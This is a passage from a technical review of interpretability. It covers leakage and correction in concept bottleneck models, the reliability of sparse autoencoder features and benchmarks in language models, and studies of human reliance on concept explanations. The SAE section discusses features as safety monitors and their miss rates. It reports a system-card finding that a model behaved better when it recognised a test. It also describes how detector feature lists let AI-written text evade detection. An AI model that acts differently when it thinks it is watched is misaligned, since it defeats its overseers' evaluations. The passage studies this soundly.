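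Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained hard models as free of leakage by definition, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that hard values can still leak information through irrelevant concepts.

Park's own model uses hard values and learns which concepts tend to occur together, so when someone corrects one concept, the model updates the others. Its accuracy on birds was 72.4%, rising to 96.9% after five corrections. An ordinary hard model reached 76.8% after five corrections. The bird data make any such method look better because each species has one fixed list of attributes, and a few correct answers nearly identify it. Patients with the same disease vary much more.

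A side channel instead gives the decision step extra numbers that have no names. This recovers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. But Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may carry information about the concept the operator is trying to correct, so the correction may only partly take effect.

GlanceNets, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced in 2022, combine a VAE that matches its latent dimensions to the concepts with a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A model trained only on 4s and 5s could then reject a 7 instead of basing a decision on meaningless concept values. Someone else then has to decide the rejected cases.

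### Whether some leakage is necessary

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Labeling concepts is expensive and nobody can list every relevant one in advance, so real concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use it.

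The paper therefore defines "benign leakage" by two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the model keeps the information about the answer that the concepts miss, and *localization* means that the information about each concept stays in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage both, the developer adds a training term that penalizes wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values.

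Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds, using only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concepts reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independently trained model without them reached 47.6%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. After several concepts were corrected, the model with the unnamed numbers was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept corrected. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained with different seeds.

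This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy came from unnamed numbers, which a doctor can't give a patient as reasons. Since the decision step in this model is a weighted sum, a developer could at least show how much of each score came from the unnamed numbers.

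The paper also acknowledges two unresolved risks. Leakage may seriously impair corrections when the data change, and models may learn misleading shortcuts, though the paper describes shortcuts as a general problem with neural networks.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues showed that localization and sufficiency don't make corrections safe. They proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as you like.

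The decision step learns to combine the predicted concepts, including their usual mistakes, with the unnamed numbers. Suppose a model often misreads wing color in shade and the unnamed numbers compensate. If someone corrects the color, the unnamed numbers still compensate, which can push the answer too far the other way.

Verghese and colleagues focused on partial corrections, because someone facing hundreds of concepts will check only a few. They trained bird models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the training term from the earlier paper, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error rose above its starting level at some point.

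They then added a second training term that penalizes any single correction that increases the error. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell by 93%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The increases were small even before this change, but they are averages over many birds, so a few decisions could have become much worse. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what the task needed, which is when leakage is supposed to be most useful.

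Espinosa Zarlenga's trade-off looks worthwhile for sorting photographs. When someone has to justify or override a decision, the unnamed information should at least be in a separate channel that people can see and measure, and the developer should show that partial corrections help.

### Acceptance tests for concept correction

A hospital can run the following tests before it lets staff correct concepts. The tests require cases that the developer didn't use for training, with true concept values recorded for each patient.

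1. **Find out what the concepts can support.** Train several decision models, from simple to flexible, on the true concept values alone. If even the flexible ones fall well short of the accuracy needed, the list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues advise against a concept-based model in that case unless more labeled concepts are available.

2. **Correct one concept at a time.** For each concept, set the value to the truth in every case and leave the others as predicted. Count the decisions that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In the chemotherapy example, this test would show 25 decisions getting worse and none getting better.

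3. **Correct several, then all.** Add corrections one by one, in many random orders and in the order that staff would probably use. Accuracy should rise, or at least not fall by more than chance would explain, at every step. Checking only the end would have missed most of the harm that Verghese and colleagues found.

4. **Use corrections from real staff.** Koh's simulated expert never made a mistake, and real ones will. User studies can then show whether the corrections people actually make improve their decisions.

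5. **Repeat everything on data from another source.** A concept value may have leaked something that predicts the answer at only one hospital, such as the signature of its scanner.

An experiment by Koh and colleagues shows why the last test matters. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The concept models misidentified 48–50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. That error rate is still far too high to assume that named concepts protect a model from such changes.

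Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, can respond well to corrections and still leak heavily. Parisini and colleagues cite results in which such a model's accuracy on birds stayed about the same after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts. A developer can check for leakage by retraining the model with the concept labels shuffled among the patients. The concept names then mean nothing, so a model that still predicts the answer well doesn't need the named concepts.

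## Sparse autoencoder features in large language models

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts before training starts. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, which can write about subjects as varied as chess, tax law and poisons. Researchers instead try to extract nameable features from a trained model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents the activations as a few active features out of a very large set. A feature that reliably marked harmful requests could help the people who oversee a model notice such requests.

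### Why the code is longer than the input

An SAE's code is longer than its input, unlike the ECG codes described earlier, which are much shorter than the recordings. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 2,304 numbers at each layer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that turned these numbers into 73,728 features. In their main comparison, about 160 features were active on an average token.

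Sparse autoencoders use a code longer than the activation vector because of the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a language model represents many more features than the vector has numbers by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Only 2,304 directions can be exactly perpendicular in that space, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps cause little confusion as long as few features are active at once. If this is right, each number takes part in many unrelated features, so reading the numbers one at a time won't show which features are active. A longer code has room to give each feature its own dimension, while a shorter one would have to pack the features even more tightly.

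The encoder and decoder are simple:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ holds the feature values. The function $\sigma$ makes most of the values zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by the feature's value and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimizes

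$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, and BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

This objective does not reward a feature for having a clear meaning or for affecting later layers, so researchers have to test whether sparse reconstruction produces meaningful features anyway.

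### How features get their labels

Nobody can name tens of thousands of features by hand, so language models write the labels. Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, for a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. Give a second copy of the language model only the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature.
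4. Score the label by the share of passages that this copy classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

A feature's label can get a high score and still be wrong. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label will probably be "Tom", and that label will get a perfect score on the test. When they informally checked some of their own labels, about half were almost exactly right and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

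Labels of this kind also describe when a feature is active, not what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined which output words each feature's direction makes more likely. In two Gemma models, about a quarter of the features favored a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "ice" and "freezer", though that share depends on the thresholds they chose. But when they paired such features with comparable ones that lacked a coherent group, in a Gemma and a Llama model, switching off the coherent feature changed the score of the associated word more in 88–100% of pairs. The remaining features may have other effects, such as influencing which earlier words the next layer draws on, and a label based on passages would not mention them.

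### Recovering features that researchers planted

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 active features. To favor the SAEs, they set the SAEs' number of features and average number of active features to the true values.

In the easier version, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 true features had a close match, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

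In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The most common could occur about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 300,000, so leaving out a rare one barely affects the average error, as with the small notch in the heartbeat. This matters for oversight because the features a safety team most wants, such as one for requests about nerve agents, may be very rare in ordinary text.

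The planted features occurred independently of each other, unlike real features. On a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, while the others reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could learn only part of what a normal SAE learns, then ran the usual tests on them. If a test measures whether an SAE found meaningful features, these restricted SAEs should do much worse on it than normal ones.

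- *Frozen decoder*: the features' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- *Frozen encoder*: random values determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The evaluation covered probing and editing as well as label quality. The probing test measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The editing test replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

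The table shows results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Label quality | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's summary, the trained SAE scores slightly higher than the best restricted version on each of the label (0.90 against 0.87) and probing (0.72 against 0.69) tests, and slightly lower than the best one on editing (0.72 against 0.73). Scores this close can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found the model's real features. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, which helps explain the probing result.

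But no single restricted version did that well on everything. The soft-frozen version, which supplied the label and editing scores, also leaves considerable room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. For comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore move substantially toward something it learned from the data. When the team raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68, and with completely fixed directions it fell to 0.55.

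Most features had poor labels when the encoder was random, so the label test detected that case. A label depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both versions with a frozen decoder had a trainable encoder. Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Trained features may well be more meaningful than these scores can show. The paper recommends training the three restricted versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately. That seems a sensible minimum for anyone selling a monitoring tool based on SAE features.

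### Benchmarks that reward worse SAEs

Some tests of sparse autoencoders have problems that show up even without comparison to a random baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests in SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests, and advises against using two of them.

One of the two tests, spurious correlation removal, resembles a fairness audit. It trains a probe on deliberately biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma, scores sometimes fell as training went on. Scores on the other test, targeted probe perturbation, did not correlate with true SAE quality at the test's usual setting.

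The remaining tests are better but often too noisy to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each, and on several tests the best-scoring variant was different for every seed. For one SAE on the Gemma layer that Korznikov's team used, he estimated that a difference between two single runs has to be about 0.035 for single-feature probing and 0.016 for labels to be reliable. By that standard, the difference between 0.72 and 0.69 in probing could be noise, while the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 in label quality is probably real but small.

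The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

### Whether another run finds the same features

The identifiability problem described earlier also applies to SAE features, because good reconstruction doesn't determine a unique set of factors. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

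More training data helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5–50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched features one to one, once by encoder similarity and once by decoder similarity. A feature had a counterpart if both matchings gave it the same partner. The two counted as the same feature only if their encoder and decoder similarities were also both above 0.7.

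| Tokens | BatchTopK: has a counterpart | BatchTopK: same feature | Standard SAE: same feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so an engineer tracking only reconstruction would have stopped training long before the features stabilized.

A feature and its counterpart can have completely different labels. One feature was labeled as medical topics, particularly cancer, while its counterpart was labeled as mathematical expressions and code. Another pair, with similarity above 0.8, had nearly identical labels, both about comparative words followed by "than".

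Even these percentages may be too high. In two of the three example pairs, the feature had the same position in both codes, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values. Runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

A company can freeze one SAE and keep using its labels, as a hospital can with an ECG encoder. But one SAE's "deception" feature is weak evidence that the language model has a single, separate representation of deception. Findings about groups of features may be more dependable, because the earlier result showed that unstable features together span much the same space in every run.

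### Features that miss cases their labels cover

Suppose a safety team finds a feature labeled "harmful requests", and every passage that activates it is a harmful request. The team still doesn't know how many harmful requests fail to activate it, and those missed cases matter most when the feature is used as a monitor.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature activates on passages similar to those known to activate it, without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They tested a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

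The new passages might have been bad imitations, so the team asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing where each came from. People rated 79% of the passages that did not activate a feature as indistinguishable from passages that did, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

Only 6% of the well-labeled features were this insensitive, but the true share may be higher. The team had to exclude 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, mostly because they were too rare or stopped responding when passages were shortened. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. The training objective rewards absorption because using one feature instead of two makes the code sparser.

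A monitor's miss rate should therefore be measured on the kinds of text it will encounter, including attempts to disguise a harmful request. Imitations of passages the feature already recognizes are an easier test.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

Researchers often look for features that are active when a behavior occurs, then try to change the behavior by altering those features. This assumes that a feature associated with a behavior also influences it. The age and heart size example showed that this assumption can be false.

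*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested the assumption on four language models. Given the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked feature for this task barely changed that probability, but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example afterward as an illustration, but their proof is general. Ordinary text shows how the output varies along the directions in which activations naturally vary, and an intervention can push the activation in a different direction.

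A better predictor is available to anyone with access to the model's internal weights. The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output $F$ is to a small change in each number of the activation $H$. The predicted effect of an edit $\Delta$, averaged over prompts, is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\, \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. When the team switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases where it changed, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. The probes scored below 50% partly because the team counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there.

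The gradient predicts the effect of editing a feature only when the change is modest. It was still useful when the edit was about as large as the feature's highest observed value, but was unreliable for most features at five times that size. Anyone planning a strong intervention has to run it and measure the result.

### Finding things nobody thought to look for

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a reassessment titled *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. According to Chanin, it found problems on a safety-relevant task similar to those reported in two academic studies. In one study, SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when labels were scarce or noisy. In the other, steering a model with SAE features worked less well than prompting it.

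These results make SAEs a poor choice when a team already knows what to look for and has labeled examples. The results matter less when the team doesn't know what to look for, because an SAE, unlike a probe, doesn't need a target. Dugan and colleagues describe work by Movva and colleagues (2025) that used SAE features to generate hypotheses about text. It found that news stories that mention surprise or shock got more engagement, and that restaurant reviews that mention food safety problems gave lower ratings. The restaurant finding is unsurprising, but it shows that the method can recover a sensible pattern without anyone suggesting it. Other people can test such a hypothesis on new data, so it doesn't matter much whether the feature would reappear in another SAE.

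Dugan's team, which included Callum McDougall, who also worked on the DeepMind reassessment, used the same strength to build detectors of AI-written text. Schools and journals use such detectors to accuse people of cheating, usually without being able to explain the result. The team took SAE features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, kept only those whose labels predicted their activity with a correlation above 0.7, and fitted a weighted sum. The table gives AUROC on the training data source and on two harder collections.

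| Detector | Same source | New COLING texts | RAID texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Grammar and style counts | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Labeled features of the fine-tuned detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Labeled features of ordinary Gemma | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The last detector was readable, and it was more accurate than the opaque one on unfamiliar text. But it is a new detector, so it doesn't explain the opaque one's decisions. The version built from the fine-tuned detector's own features had much the same weakness on unfamiliar text.

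The team also checked whether the labels matched what drove the decisions. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one labeled feature at a time, then compared the change in the score with the feature's calculated importance. For peer reviews, the correlation was about 0.8 among features with good labels. For general text it was 0.41–0.62, so a person contesting a result there should treat the listed reasons with more caution.

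The labels were most useful for showing what was wrong with a test. Every detector in the study spotted AI-written peer reviews almost perfectly, which looked suspicious. One of the strongest features was a pair of colons after a bold heading, which occurred in 54,293 reviews written by GPT-4o and 11 written by people. Another was the word "thorough", which also appeared in 9,606 human reviews. An auditor can read this list and decide whether such quirks are acceptable grounds for an accusation. The list also helps people evade detection. When a language model used it to rewrite each document three times, 60–100% of AI-written documents passed as human, compared with at most 8.7% after a generic request to make the text sound more human.

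AI companies have started to use internal features when assessing models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that features related to fake or suspicious scenarios grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on recognizing a test. This is a good way to use imperfect features, because the conclusion doesn't rest on their labels alone. But the suppression could have disrupted something else, so researchers also need to test the effect of equally large changes to unrelated features.

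A newer approach, used in *LatentQA* (2024) and *Activation Oracles* (2025), trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences, without a fixed list of features. An answer like "the model suspects a test" is easier to understand than a list of 160 features, but it may be a plausible guess based on the topic of the text. It needs the same checks as a feature label, including checking whether changing the activation changes the behavior as the answer implies.

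### Certifying an SAE and limiting false discoveries

Two proposals would put numerical limits on how wrong an SAE analysis can be. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, certify how well an SAE preserves a language model's predictions. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how well it predicts the next token. To limit which features the reconstruction may use, they first collect a pool of features that were active on separate calibration texts. The certificate rests on this inequality:

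$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's average prediction loss, and $R(h)$ is the loss when the reconstruction uses only features from the pool. The gap $\epsilon$ is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full SAE reconstruction. The last term covers texts that need a feature outside the pool. It multiplies their share, $\eta$, by the largest possible difference in loss, $\Delta$. The final certificate adds a margin for the error from measuring these quantities on a limited sample.

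Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. "Informative" means only that the guaranteed loss is lower than that of guessing uniformly among all possible tokens. For GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, far worse than any usable language model. The certificate also covers average loss, so an SAE could be certified and still lose information that matters in rare, dangerous requests. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make clear that the certificate doesn't apply to the meaning of single features. Korznikov's soft-frozen SAE explained nearly as much variance as the fully trained one, so it might well get a certificate too.

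The other proposal deals with false discoveries. If a researcher checks 32,000 features for a link with some behavior, hundreds may appear linked by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a statistical method called knockoffs. It creates an artificial twin for each feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. A classifier then receives all the features and all the twins. Each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its twin's:

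$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A feature unrelated to the outcome is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1$$

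Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 movie reviews labeled as positive or negative. It kept 129 features. At most 11 features could have had equally large negative scores, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have exceeded the limit.

The guarantee requires knowing the features' distribution. Enkhbayar approximated it with a bell curve, which poorly fits features that are often exactly zero, so the real error rate could be higher than 10%. The paper concludes that about 75% of the features are noise or spurious, but a feature can miss the threshold because the sample was too small or because another feature carries the same information.

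The method shows that the 129 features encode something about a review's sentiment, but not that Pythia uses them. Researchers could still use it to shorten a list of candidates before running more resource-intensive tests.

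## Measuring whether people decide better with readable features

A feature can be stable, readable and used by the model without helping the doctor who sees it. The doctor may ignore it, misread it, or find it so convincing that they accept a wrong answer. To find out whether readable features help, researchers must have people make decisions with and without them and count the mistakes.

### Four groups and two kinds of case

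A good experiment assigns people at random to one of four groups:

- *No help*: people see only the email, image or scan.
- *Label only*: they also see the model's answer.
- *Label with concepts*: they also see which named concepts the model detected.
- *Correctable concepts*: they can also change a concept and see whether the model's answer changes.

Researchers need the label-only group to tell whether the readable features helped or whether any decent model would have helped as much, and the no-help group to tell whether the model helped at all.

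The researchers also need to score the cases the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. Suppose doctors working alone are right 70% of the time on both kinds of case. With help, they are right on 90% of the cases the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If the model's accuracy is 80%, the doctors' overall accuracy with help is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%, ten points better than without it. If a new scanner then lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, the doctors' accuracy falls to 70%, the same as without help. If the model's accuracy drops below 60%, they would do better alone. The hospital could not have predicted this from the first trial's overall score alone.

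### Appropriate reliance and overreliance

Overreliance means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. According to a definition in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people rely on a model appropriately if they can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Agreeing with the model more often therefore doesn't necessarily mean deciding better.

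One way to measure this is to ask for a decision before showing the advice and again afterward. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework by Schemmer and colleagues that uses two scores:

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, then switched to correct advice}}{\text{all cases wrong at first with correct advice}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right at first, then resisted wrong advice}}{\text{all cases right at first with wrong advice}}$$

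Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. A doctor who switches to the model's answer in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps their own answer in 6 of 10 cases of the second kind scores 0.75 and 0.6.

The framework leaves out cases in which the person's first answer was wrong, the advice was also wrong, and the person kept their first answer. An older definition counts these as overreliance, although the advice did not change the answer.

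Other researchers skip these categories and check whether people with the model make better decisions than people without it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. The largest study of correctable concepts took this approach.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested all four groups on two tasks, with 705 participants. In one task, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 identified birds as one of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The model used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

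| Accuracy | No help | Label only | Label with concepts | Correctable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows, all | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows, model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the three helped groups did not differ significantly from one another. On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, while the label-only group did not. Neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group, so we can't conclude that concepts helped more than the label. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%, and the helped groups did little better than that.

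Concepts helped most clearly on the emails the model got wrong. People who saw concepts they couldn't change were right on 68% of these, compared with 55% for the label-only group. But people without any help did about as well as those with concepts. The concepts seem to have kept people from being misled by the label, without making them better at spotting fraud than they already were. The group that could correct concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails, which is odd if people catch errors by correcting concepts.

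The same protection did not appear with the sparrow images. Accuracy on the images the model got wrong was roughly 69% without help, 55% with the label and 50% with fixed concepts, calculated from the rounded figures in the table. Bogani and colleagues report 60% for correctable concepts. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the largest came close to significance (p = 0.058). Taken at face value, every kind of help made people less accurate on the model's mistakes, and fixed concepts did so the most, but overall accuracy rose because the model was usually right.

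### People who never correct anything

About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). The others mostly used the correction option as intended. On sparrows, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. On emails, where the concepts were vaguer, the figures were 22% and 9%.

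When the team excluded people who never made a correction, accuracy with correctable sparrow concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). This is the study's strongest evidence that correction helps, but the exclusion means the comparison is no longer random. People who click on concepts may also look at the birds more carefully. The label-only group surely included some careless people too, but the team couldn't identify and remove them from their behavior.

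Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection problem but argue that it can't fully explain the result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. This argument is only partly reassuring, because the estimated advantage over unaided people grew on emails too. The odds ratio for a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 on emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 on sparrows. Care may also matter more in an unfamiliar task.

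They attribute the three-point rise mainly to better resistance to the model's errors, since accuracy on the images the model got wrong rose from 60% to 65%. But the model got only two images in ten wrong, so this added about one point to the total. Accuracy on the images it got right rose from 89% to 91%, which added about 1.6 points. The advantage over the label-only group was also significant only on the images the model got right.

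Correction had a good chance of working on the sparrows because the decision step was reliable when the concepts were right. It identified all 59 test birds correctly from the recorded concept values, which are the same for every bird of a species. The team also trained the decision step separately from the concept detectors, which limits leakage, so corrections were less likely to make its decisions worse.

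### When correction seems to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to identify, and people use the corrections. Two of the researchers labeled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of the labels for birds and 74% for emails, which supports the team's view that the email concepts were fuzzier.

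These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from comparing two tasks that differ in many other ways. The result on misclassified emails also fits them poorly, because concepts had their clearest effect there even though the task was familiar, the concepts were fuzzy, and nobody could change them.

A better reason to allow corrections comes from an exploratory analysis of sparrows that the model identified correctly despite getting some concepts wrong. People who couldn't correct the concepts tended to reject the correct answer more often as concept errors increased, while people who could correct them did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), although neither trend was significant on its own. A visible mistake such as a missing white throat may make people doubt a correct answer, and fixing it may show them that the answer doesn't depend on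 it.

Active users also became slightly more skeptical of the model. In both tasks, they gave it lower ratings than the label-only group did for whether it could outperform a novice. The two groups' overall trust scores did not differ significantly.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concepts that users can correct with 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. It showed 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for each. Half the participants also saw heatmaps.

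The experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they made no corrections, nearly 12 percentage points above its accuracy, but with its initial answer only 65.6% of the time when they made corrections. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections help people match their trust to the model's accuracy, and that people who make none trust it too much.

The evidence doesn't support that strong a conclusion. All 12 experts could make corrections, so the comparison is between diagnoses where they chose to and diagnoses where they did not. The percentages are of individual diagnoses, 72 of 88 without corrections and 21 of 32 with them. An expert who already disagrees with the model has a good reason to move the sliders, and that alone would produce lower initial agreement in the cases with corrections.

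After corrections, agreement with the model's final answer was 65.6%, the same as at the start. Agreement was 78.1% when a match with any answer the model gave along the way was counted, but corrections could not lower that figure.

The seven experts who made corrections averaged 78.6% accuracy, and the five who made none averaged 78.0%. With so few people, the study could have missed a meaningful benefit or harm. It also had no comparison group that worked unaided, with only labels, or with fixed concepts, so it can't show whether the model or its concepts helped the experts.

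The same team had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. This experiment did include label-only groups. Seeing concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Making corrections increased agreement with the model but did not significantly improve accuracy. Each group had only 13 people, and the concepts described the cards in play, which are much easier to check than a skin lesion.

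### Accuracy, confidence and trust in melanoma diagnosis

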